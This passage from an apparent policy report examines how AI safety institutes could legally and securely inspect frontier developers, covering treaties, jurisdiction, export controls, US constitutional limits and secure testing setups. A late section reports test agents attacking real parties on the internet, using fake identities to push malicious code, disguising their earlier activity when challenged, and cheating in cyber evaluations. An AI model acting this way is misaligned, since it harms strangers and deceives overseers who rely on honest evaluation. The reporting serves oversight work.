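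It also shows that international inspectors can examine private companies. Each member state must make its companies cooperate, usually through a national law and an office that escorts the inspectors. The United States accepted more intrusive inspection under its 1987 missile treaty with the Soviet Union, which allowed Soviet and then Russian inspectors to stay at the gates of a privately owned rocket plant in Utah for 13 years. Inspecting an AI laboratory would raise different questions under American law, but there is a precedent for foreign inspectors at a private American company.

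Inspection would be easier because there are few frontier developers. Belfield estimates that there are five to ten, whereas the OPCW chooses from thousands of industrial sites. An AI inspectorate could visit every developer several times a year with a staff of perhaps a few hundred. Updating the rules quickly would be difficult. The IAEA took about six years after the discoveries in Iraq to produce the Additional Protocol, so an AI treaty would have to let its technical staff change the tests without a new round of negotiations.

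### The Manchester Compact

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, for 2027 and wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. 10 Downing Street describes four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks
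- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it

The guardrail on independent experts could lead to inspection, but it leaves open who would appoint the experts and whether a company could refuse them. An auditor chosen and paid by the developer might satisfy it, and so might an international inspector with a legal right of entry. AISI planned to publish proposed standards before the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026, and these may narrow the choice.

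Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. This could help Kenya sooner than any treaty, although AISI could share only what developers and the US government let it see.

IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) says agreement is due at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027. That leaves about a year, which is enough for a political declaration but very little time for a treaty with inspectors. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which relays a Politico report, lists the main obstacles as American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

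The plan could also delay a British access law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before introducing dedicated legislation at home. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had warned against waiting. If the G20 fails to agree, Britain could reach the end of 2027 without a compact or a statute.

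### The United States and China

The US administration opposed new international bodies before Burnham made his proposal. A White House official said on 1 September that Washington would press G20 members not to create any new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*). Later that month Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, the Associated Press reported.

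Trump's position on China has become less clear. On 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ noted that he gave no details of their content or when negotiations would start. Trump may object less to limits he negotiates with Xi than to an organisation in which other countries have votes. If so, a bilateral agreement has better prospects than the G20 plan, but it might give Britain, Kenya and all other countries no access.

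The announcement followed several months of talks. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that negotiators had discussed AI during trade consultations. Days later the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November.

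On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two countries had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

Exchanging methods is a modest start on home-state testing. If American and Chinese testers used the same test for a risk such as a model escaping from a closed network, each government could at least interpret the other's results. But neither has promised to share results, and each would decide what to report through an incident channel.

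The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added little that anyone could check. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (2026) reports that the Chinese account promised greater cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. It is unclear whether the dialogue held a formal session there. Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed people must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentioned this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

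China has been more welcoming towards international institutions, at least in principle. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supported United Nations talks on a body to govern AI, and China has since founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with other states. In Shenzhen, Xi called for China and the United States to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites the state news agency Xinhua.

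China does not agree in any of these statements to admit foreign inspectors to its AI companies. But it has admitted OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants since the 1990s, under rules that apply equally to the United States. It might consider a similar bargain for AI if American laboratories were open to inspection on the same terms. The chip dispute makes this less likely. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and Beijing objected.

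Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the Miami summit in December. They could realistically agree on a list of tests that each country would run on its own models before release. Each country could go further and let the other's experts watch one of those tests, which would expose few secrets and give both governments some practice at admitting an inspector.

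## Legal limits on inspecting a developer, at home and abroad

Until a treaty admits foreign inspectors, an institute that wants more access than a developer offers has to rely on its own country's law. International law restricts enforcing a rule abroad much more than making one. Britain's Parliament can pass a law about what a company does in San Francisco, but British officials cannot enter the company's building there, seize its computers or arrest its staff unless the United States agrees.

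The classic authority on the limits of a state's power abroad is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship at sea and sank it, killing eight people. Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch after the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled that Turkey could apply its law to an accident outside its territory, but that no state may use its powers inside another without permission. Turkey could prosecute the officer because he had come to Turkey. Britain's ability to enforce an access law would likewise depend on what the developer has in Britain.

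### What a developer has in Britain

British authorities have the most power over a developer with an office in London. They can question staff there, fine the British company, collect the fine from its bank account and prosecute a manager who lies to them. A manager in California would be much harder to prosecute. The extradition treaty between Britain and the United States covers only conduct that both countries can punish with at least a year in prison, and American law has no offence of refusing access to AISI.

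A developer's London office may not hold the models and records AISI wants to inspect. In 2017 the Serious Fraud Office gave a demand for documents to an executive of KBR, Inc., an American engineering company, while she was in London for a meeting. The Supreme Court quashed the demand in 2021 because KBR, Inc. did no business of its own in Britain and Parliament had not clearly extended the power to documents such a company held abroad. In 2024 the Court of Appeal reached the opposite result under competition law, letting officials demand documents from BMW's parent company in Germany. An access law should therefore state explicitly that it covers models and records held abroad.

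Sales give a regulator leverage because a company that ignores its demands can lose customers. Italy has tried to use this leverage on two AI developers. In March 2023 its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, improved its privacy notices and age checks, and restored the service within about a month. In January 2025 the same authority questioned DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, which replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered a block, but people could still download DeepSeek's published models from other websites.

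A public contract avoids the problem of jurisdiction because the company agrees to its terms. A ministry could buy a model only if the developer let AISI test each new version first. But a company would not accept a delay costing it £100 million for a contract worth £20 million a year.

British inspectors with a warrant could also enter a data centre in Britain, even if an American company was renting it. But they might find only encrypted files, and a developer that expected an inspection could train its next model in another country.

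| Developer | What it has in Britain | Strongest British lever | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Its headquarters and many researchers, plus Google's sales and a data centre in Hertfordshire | Orders to the British company and its staff | Systems that only the American parent controls |
| Anthropic | A London office and British customers | Fines on British assets and the loss of British sales | Models and staff in San Francisco |
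| OpenAI | A London office and British customers | The same as for Anthropic | Models and staff in San Francisco |
| DeepSeek | British users, but no known office | A ban on its app and on public-sector use | Anything it has not published |

Britain is better placed to inspect Google DeepMind than any other frontier developer. If a researcher in London can open an unreleased model from her desk, an access law could require her to open it for an inspector. British competition officials already have a similar power to demand electronic information accessible from the premises they search. Google could respond by moving the model to a system that only its American staff can open.

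Britain cannot credibly threaten Anthropic or OpenAI with a fine larger than what the company would lose by leaving the country. Suppose a developer has £40 million of assets in Britain and expects £150 million in profit from British customers. It would lose £190 million by leaving without paying, so a £1 billion fine would deter it no more than a £190 million fine.

### Ofcom and 4chan

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, has tried using its legal power to demand information from 4chan, an online forum run by an American company with no presence in Britain. The forum has more than 20 million visitors a month. Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026) reports that about 7% of them are British, and that the site mentions this to attract advertisers. Ofcom decided that these facts were enough to bring 4chan under the Online Safety Act.

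On 14 April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk that users would encounter illegal content, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025). In a second demand, it asked about 4chan's worldwide revenue. 4chan supplied neither, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, to which daily penalties added £6,000. In March 2026 Ofcom fined it another £520,000, mostly because 4chan had no effective age checks.

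By then 4chan had sued Ofcom in Washington. *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026), by the law firm Katten, lists 4chan's main arguments. 4chan claimed that Ofcom had bypassed the UK-US treaty on legal assistance by emailing its demands, and that the demands violated American constitutional rights to free speech, due process and freedom from unreasonable searches.

Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed 4chan and Kiwi Farms' lawsuit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026 because American law generally protects foreign government bodies from lawsuits. He did not decide whether Ofcom's demands were constitutional or whether it could collect its fines in the United States (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). But he said that Ofcom would probably need an American court to collect the money, and that 4chan could defend itself there.

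The judge gave two reasons why such a defence might succeed, in passages quoted by 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*. American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and they do not have to enforce foreign penalties even when the Constitution is not at issue. These remarks do not bind other judges. The second reason would matter more to an AI developer, because a company that refuses to let AISI test a model has a much weaker free speech defence than a forum that publishes its users' opinions. The company could still rely on the rule about penalties, as the forum could.

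On 20 October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that companies had paid only two of the eleven fines issued under the Act since March 2025. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, Tsai (2026) relays a report from the political blog Guido Fawkes that four of the sites had blocked British users and three had changed nothing. Ofcom had counted 16 fines by March, so the two totals were probably counted differently. Dawes said that if foreign courts obstructed collection, Ofcom might at some point have to accept "that we won’t be able to recover that money".

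Ofcom can still ask a British court to make internet providers block 4chan, or to make payment companies and advertisers stop dealing with it. Byrne, who represents 4chan, writes that his client has "already priced that in". He is not neutral, but a company with no British staff or assets can probably withstand losing 7% of its visitors.

Ofcom has done much better against companies with substantial business in Britain. On 30 October the High Court dismissed challenges by Meta, X and TikTok to Ofcom's demands for information, according to Legal 500's *When Ofcom Asks For Your Data, Saying No Just Got Harder* (2026). The court held that Ofcom decides what information it needs, and that judges will intervene only if the decision is irrational. Judges assess for themselves whether a demand is proportionate, but a company has to prove how much extra work the demand creates.

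British courts would probably treat a demand from AISI in much the same way. They have not yet decided how to weigh the combined burden of repeated demands, which could matter if AISI wanted to test every major version of a model.

Two bills in Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, would make it riskier for foreign regulators to pursue American companies by letting Americans sue the regulators in federal court over their orders. Byrne, who campaigns for the GRANITE Act, describes it as a shield against foreign censorship, so it may not cover a demand to test a model. It would still make such a demand politically harder.

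### When the home state forbids access

A developer's own government may forbid it from giving AISI access, even if the developer wants to. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US Commerce Department's June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied even to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. The directive also cut AISI off from Fable 5, which the institute had already tested.

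This was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department used an "is informed" letter notifying a company that it needs a licence to export something. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, says these letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires.

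Lawyers disagree about whether the law supports the order. Export rules cover both technology that leaves the country and "deemed exports", in which a company reveals controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. Lawfare considers the legal basis plausible, at least at first sight. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog is more doubtful, because letting people use a model may not reveal the model to them. Users do receive the model's answers, but the letter restricted the models themselves and did not say which answers would contain controlled technology.

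Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* sets out the case for each side. If officials thought someone could bypass Fable's safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks, they had reason to stop access first and examine the technical dispute later. Anthropic replied that the method it had seen exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

For AISI, the answer probably depends on the kind of access:

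- If a developer sends the weights to London, it exports them in the ordinary sense, because a file leaves the country.
- If British staff read the code or weights in San Francisco, the developer has probably made a deemed export.
- If AISI queries the model remotely, the law is uncertain, because AISI receives the model's answers but not the model.

Some exports do not need a licence. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a licence requirement for the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A letter like the one to Anthropic can impose a new requirement on one company within a day. The company would struggle to overturn it, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. A person who deliberately breaks the rules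 can go to prison for up to 20 years, so few executives would ignore such a letter to comply with a British statute.

The June restrictions were temporary, and the White House's September request was apparently not a formal order. But the department could turn such a request into a formal order by sending a similar letter.

China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. AISI is neither a court nor a law enforcement body, but a British regulator with the power to fine a developer might count as a law enforcement body. Britain would struggle to object to the principle, since its own Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980 lets ministers forbid companies to comply with certain foreign demands for documents.

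### Searches and records under the US Constitution

The US Constitution limits what American authorities can do, so it would not stop AISI from making a demand in London. It would apply if Congress gave CAISI a right of access, or if American officials entered a developer's premises on AISI's behalf.

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho refused to admit a workplace safety inspector who had no warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the company but made warrants for such inspections fairly easy to get. An inspector can get one without evidence that the company has broken the law if officials chose the business under a neutral plan. A law that sent CAISI to every developer above a computing threshold once a year would probably meet this standard.

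In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the US Supreme Court allowed a search of a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant. It held that businesses in closely regulated industries can expect less privacy, and that inspectors may search them without a warrant if three conditions are met. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, the searches must be necessary to that regulation, and the law must limit when, where and how inspectors carry them out.

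Frontier AI probably does not qualify for the exception that allows inspections of closely regulated industries without a warrant, because it has no long history of close regulation. Inspectors could still make surprise visits, because a judge can issue a warrant without telling the company. A developer would therefore not necessarily have time to delete its logs.

In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a city rule that required hotels to show their guest registers to police on demand. An owner who refused could be arrested on the spot, and the court objected that owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. It also noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

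Congress could require a developer to hand over training logs, but the developer would need a chance to challenge the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. An administrative law judge could hear the challenge, so it need not cause a long delay.

### Trade secrets, access to property and compelled speech

Model weights and training methods lose much of their value if competitors learn them. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. In that case, a pesticide manufacturer objected to the Environmental Protection Agency's use and disclosure of its safety data. The Court held that the government could owe compensation if the agency had promised to keep data confidential and then disclosed it.

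Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted after a 1978 law set out how the agency could use such data, because the company knew the terms when it chose to apply for permission to sell its products. Congress could similarly make access a condition of releasing a model, and should specify from the start which foreign institutes may see the results. If CAISI promised secrecy and later gave a developer's training methods to AISI, the developer might have a strong claim for compensation.

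A developer would probably cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the government argued that raisin growers gave up part of their crop in return for permission to sell the rest. The court said that selling raisins was not a special government benefit, and distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A model that can attack a hospital's network seems closer to a pesticide. The argument for making inspection a condition of sale would be weaker if the developer used the model only internally, because it would not be asking for permission to sell anything.

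Keeping an assessor on site also raises the question of whether physical access amounts to a taking of the developer's property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that California had taken property by letting union organisers enter farms for up to three hours a day on 120 days a year. The court said that health and safety inspections generally would not be takings. That exception should help an embedded assessor, although a developer might argue that a year on its premises goes beyond an ordinary inspection.

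The First Amendment limits what the government can compel a company to say. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed a state to require factual, uncontroversial information in lawyers' advertising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and extremism. The court thought these reports forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects.

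Test scores and logs are largely factual, so a law requiring developers to give them to a regulator in confidence would probably survive a legal challenge. A duty to publish an opinion on whether a model threatens humanity would be easier to challenge.

### Foreign inspectors at American chemical plants

The United States already allows foreign inspection within these constitutional limits. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets OPCW inspectors enter private American plants, accompanied by American officials.

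1. The government asks the plant's owner for consent.
2. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, officials ask a judge for an administrative warrant. They have to show that the treaty covers the plant and that inspectors selected it by neutral criteria, much as *Barlow's* requires.
3. If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, which another country has requested, officials need a criminal search warrant. The Senate insisted on this stricter standard, which requires evidence giving probable cause to believe that there has been a violation.
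4. An owner who still obstructs the inspectors faces a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation.

The same law exempts companies' confidential information from public disclosure requests. It also lets a company seek compensation from the US government if an inspector's actions amount to a taking of its property, which could include its trade secrets. The Senate added a condition that samples collected in the United States could not go to a foreign laboratory. An AI law could similarly let AISI test a system on American computers without taking the weights or raw logs out of the United States.

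The 1998 law also has a serious weakness. It lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention gives the inspected country no such veto. If an AI law contained the same exception, the president could refuse inspection of a model with exceptional skill at cyberattack, which other governments would have the most reason to inspect.

### Protections in Britain and Europe

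British and EU authorities have somewhat more freedom to inspect companies on their own territory. The European Convention on Human Rights protects business premises, and British courts apply it through the Human Rights Act 1998. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France because its competition inspectors had searched companies without a judge's approval or other strong safeguards. In later cases, the court accepted that a thorough court review after the search could sometimes make up for the lack of a warrant.

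Trade secrets law in Britain and the EU does not let a company withhold information that another law requires it to give to a public authority. Officials must still protect what they receive, and companies can normally withhold confidential legal advice. EU competition investigators can demand documents that prove a breach, but under *Orkem v. Commission* (1989) they cannot make a company admit to one. A European or British access law could adopt all these rules without seriously limiting a safety institute's tests.

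### One request to a developer in California

Suppose the developer of Heron has its headquarters in San Francisco and a sales office in London, and Parliament has passed an access law. In March 2027 an intermediate version of Heron outperforms the company's best public model at coding, and AISI demands to test it. The table shows the obstacles AISI would face if the company and then the US government objected.

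| Step | Legal obstacle | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI demands access to Heron | The law may not cover a model that nobody in Britain can use yet | Parliament, by stating that it does |
| AISI delivers the demand by email | The company may dispute whether this is valid under American law | Parliament, by making developers that sell in Britain name a British representative |
| The company refuses, and a regulator fines it £500 million | California's law on recognising foreign judgments excludes fines | The United States, although the regulator can still seize British assets |
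| The company offers remote testing, but the Commerce Department requires a licence | Testing without one could be a crime | The US government |
| AISI wants to examine Heron in San Francisco | British officials have no powers there | The US government, and the company if the visit is voluntary |
| American officials enter the offices on AISI's behalf | The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant if the company refuses | Congress, by creating a warrant procedure |

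AISI's government could also ask an American court for help. Under Section 1782, a federal law, a judge can order someone in the United States to provide documents or testimony for a foreign proceeding. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this could include a competition investigation by the European Commission. A British regulator investigating Heron's developer might therefore obtain logs, although AISI would have a weaker claim because it does not decide cases. Judges can also refuse such requests, as the lower court eventually did in *Intel*. Even if a judge ordered the developer to provide documents, the order would not let AISI test Heron.

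The US government could remove its own restrictions without giving AISI any power on American soil. The US and UK already have an agreement of this kind for criminal investigations. American law used to prevent technology companies from giving British police the contents of users' messages unless the request went through the US authorities. Since October 2022, the agreement has let British authorities send orders directly to American companies in serious criminal cases. It removed the American barrier, but the duty to comply comes from British law.

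A similar agreement on AI could give AISI a standing export licence, set a deadline for any American review and specify where British examiners may work. Britain would still have to enforce its demands with its own fines, but the company would no longer have to break one country's law to comply with the other's. The United States would presumably want something in return, such as access for CAISI to Google DeepMind's staff and systems in London.

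An agreement with China would be harder to get. For years, China stopped American regulators from inspecting the Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress passed a law to remove those companies from American stock exchanges if China kept blocking inspections, and in 2022 China let inspectors examine the auditors' files in Hong Kong. Britain alone could not threaten DeepSeek with a comparable loss, because the company has no known British office and gives many of its models away.

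## Whether inspectors can see enough without exposing secrets or causing harm

A government with the legal power to inspect a developer still has to show that its inspectors can keep secrets and run tests safely. Developers worry that inspectors could leak valuable information or help thieves reach it. Several tests in 2026 also resulted in attacks on real organisations that had nothing to do with the testing.

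### Why developers and security officials worry

A developer protects its weights partly by letting very few people access them. Each inspector with deep access adds a password and a laptop that a foreign intelligence service could hack, and a person it could bribe or threaten. A thief who copied the weights could remove the model's safeguards, and nobody could get the copy back. Training methods may be even easier to steal, because an inspector could remember the most valuable ideas.

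The inspectors' findings are also sensitive. A list of ways past a model's safeguards would be as useful to an attacker as to the developer trying to fix them. AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, so a foreign developer might wonder whether Britain would report every flaw it found or keep some for its own intelligence work. American officials showed similar caution in September 2026 when, as ITPro reported, they wanted to review new models before foreign partners saw them.

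Freedom-of-information requests could also expose secrets. AISI belongs to a government department, so anyone can request its documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. The Act protects information that a company supplied in confidence, but that exemption generally doesn't cover documents that officials wrote themselves, such as AISI's test results. AISI could withhold those on national security or commercial grounds, but it would have to show that secrecy served the public interest better than disclosure. Parliament could fix this fairly easily by writing a ban on disclosure into an access law, because the Act exempts anything that another law forbids an authority to disclose.

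English courts can also order someone outside a lawsuit to hand over relevant documents. If the hospital that Heron's agents broke into sued the developer in London, its lawyers might ask the court for AISI's file on Heron. Ministers could object that disclosure would harm the public interest, but a judge would decide whether AISI had to hand over the file.

A developer that trusts AISI may not trust AISI's partners. In 2024, AISI agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them, and in 2026 it announced closer cooperation with Australia and Germany.

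These are good reasons to control access carefully, but they don't justify refusing it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers and the penetration testers they hire to break into their systems. Too little access also has risks. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about loss of control. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, add that excessive caution could delay safety research and concentrate power over AI in fewer hands.

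### The RUSI study of secure access

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) noted that AI evaluation lacked widely recognised security standards of the kind used in the nuclear industry. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to lay the groundwork for some. They held three online workshops for RUSI between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers. They identified seven ways in which outside access could go wrong:

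- someone steals the model, by copying its weights or training an imitation on its answers
- someone learns enough about the training methods to build a similar model
- someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden fault
- someone finds a way past its safeguards
- someone exposes sensitive material by accident
- an attacker steals an evaluator's password or key
- an evaluator's access stays open after the work has ended

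The researchers rated these risks as low, medium or high for each kind of access. Permission to change a model's internals received the highest ratings overall. Permission to read them carried a high risk of both theft and accidental exposure. Queries were among the safest, but still carried a medium risk of theft because someone could use the answers to imitate the model. Evaluation results carried a high risk of accidental exposure, which supports the worry about inspectors' own files.

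The closest real case they cite is Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta gave the model to approved outside researchers without adequate controls, and the complete weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

Hurel and colleagues propose that evaluators get only the access they need, through accounts that expire automatically. Developers would log evaluators' sessions, screen staff and require hardware security keys. They would also check an evaluator's security before granting access. Contracts would require evaluators to report breaches and to destroy data when they finish. The researchers also want developers and evaluators to agree on common terms for levels of access and to revise the ratings as evidence accumulates.

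Most of these measures are already normal in cybersecurity, so institutes could adopt them quickly. The ratings deserve more caution because they rest largely on expert judgement, the researchers call them indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Google supported the project financially. The study excluded access by government regulators, so it does not cover freedom-of-information requests or an institute's links to intelligence agencies.

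### Four ways to arrange access

An institute can query a model remotely, work in a supervised room at the developer's offices, run its tests on a sealed computer, or hold its own copy of the weights.

| Arrangement | What inspectors can examine | What could leak | Main cost | Tried with a frontier developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote queries | The model's behaviour, with filters on or off | The test questions, if the developer records them, and answers that could train an imitation | Computing | Yes, routinely by AISI and CAISI |
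| Supervised room | Models, logs, internal systems and staff | Unrelated company secrets, and what the inspectors are looking for | Travel and staff time on both sides | Yes, by METR at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Sealed computer | Whatever the agreed program measures, possibly including activity inside the model | Only the agreed results, unless someone defeats the machine's protection | Special hardware and expert checks of the program | Hurel and colleagues recommend it but report no trial |
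| Copy held by the institute | The whole model, including how it changes with retraining | The weights, if someone breaks into the institute | Chips, and security as good as the developer's | Meta gave outside researchers copies of LLaMA, which leaked |

Remote queries protect the weights well but may reveal a lot about the institute. AISI reported that an agent inside a closed test environment identified the institute and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. If a similar agent ran on a developer's computers, the developer could read everything it worked out. The European Commission can already stop developers from logging its tests, and a law could do the same for an institute.

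A supervised room offers stronger physical security, but inspectors may come across secrets they were not looking for. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising inspectors, keeping them away from unrelated work and limiting what they take out. Brundage and colleagues would let only part of an audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest that an AI system could summarise documents too sensitive to share. That would protect the developer, but the inspectors would have to trust the summary. Charnock and colleagues report that METR and Redwood had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of their analysis at OpenAI.

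An institute with its own copy of the model's weights could examine the model however it liked and keep its tests entirely secret from the developer. But it would become another target for anyone trying to steal the weights, and a small institute would struggle to match the security of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

### A secret test on a secret model

A sealed computer is most useful when neither side can show the other what it has. It relies on chips that keep data encrypted even from the machine's owner and that can prove which program they are running. Suppose AISI has 200 secret multiple-choice questions about biological weapons and wants to put them to Heron. It could work like this:

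1. AISI and the developer agree on a program that asks the questions, marks the answers and releases only the total score. Both check its code, which does not contain the questions.
2. The program starts on the sealed computer, and the chip produces a signed record showing that nobody has altered it.
3. The developer sends Heron's weights and AISI sends its questions and answers, all encrypted. Each side checks the record before it gives the machine its key.
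4. Heron answers the questions inside the machine and gets 131 right.
5. Both sides receive the score, and the machine deletes everything else.

A score from 0 to 200 has 201 possible values, so it contains less than 8 bits of information (log₂ 201 ≈ 7.7). If Heron's weights take up a terabyte, they contain 8 trillion bits. From the score, AISI could not learn anything useful about the weights, and the developer could not work out the questions.

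AISI might also want to read 500 words of Heron's reasoning on each question. That would come to 100,000 words, or roughly 0.6 megabytes, still less than a millionth of the size of the weights. Only AISI could receive this text, because it would reveal the questions. The developer would then have to accept that some of its model's unfiltered advice on biological weapons would leave the machine.

The developer could cheat by loading a weaker model than the one it serves to customers. To detect this, the machine could produce a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. AISI would then need to compare it with a fingerprint from the computers that serve customers, so those computers would also need a way to prove what they were running.

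The chips are not completely secure either. In October 2025 academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from this kind of hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. Neither AISI nor the developer would therefore want the machine in the other's building, but they could put it at a third site and both watch it.

This approach suits short tests with clear answers better than long tests of agents. In AISI's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens (fragments of text), according to Help Net Security. If AISI had received only a score of 12 out of 12, with no record of what the model did, it would have had little chance of noticing the misconfigured router.

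### When a test attacks strangers

Hurel and colleagues concentrated on harm that people cause, deliberately or by accident, rather than on models that misbehave on their own. In July 2026, two months after they published, models misbehaved on their own in AISI's tests.

AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. As usual in its cyber tests, the models had internet access and the developers' cyber filters were off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

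The worst case was the agent that used invented identities to get malicious code approved. It targeted a public software project and one of its maintainers. AISI reports that when someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public instructions that later agents found and used. OpenAI reports that a server set up during the tests hosted attack code on the public internet, though the setup did not work.

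AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it, and a member of the public opened it in an isolated environment as a precaution.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it on 28 July. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so agents had been targeting real people for up to three days. General security monitoring detected data leaving through the Tor anonymity network. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

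The law firm Pinsent Masons says AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including that nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by exceeding its limits. Better instructions would probably help, but some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

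AISI had some warning. On 21 July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. This was less serious than deceiving strangers, but it was a reason to reconsider allowing models open internet access. AISI acknowledges that it did not revisit the decision to allow it quickly enough as models improved.

Private evaluators and developers have made similar mistakes. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), misconfigured tests let Claude models into the real systems of three organisations between April and July. Irregular, which runs cyber tests for developers, explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it invented a company name for one test without realising that the name matched a real internet domain. It also told OpenAI on 29 July about an incident involving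 OpenAI's models. Meta reported a breach too, according to SecurityWeek, and Google has acknowledged one.

Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models and later resumed them with stricter requirements for evaluators, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). One evaluator's mistake can therefore interrupt access for others. AISI paused its own highest-risk cyber tests and resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

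### What the law should require of inspectors

An access law should hold institutes to standards at least as strict as those for developers. Besides punishing leaks, the confidentiality clause could list the bodies that may receive information and forbid officials to use it for unrelated purposes. It could also require the institute to tell the developer within a fixed time about any flaw in the developer's systems, to address the fear that intelligence agencies might keep the flaw secret. Independent security experts should check the institute before it receives sensitive access and at regular intervals afterwards.

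To prevent harmful tests, the law could require an institute to:

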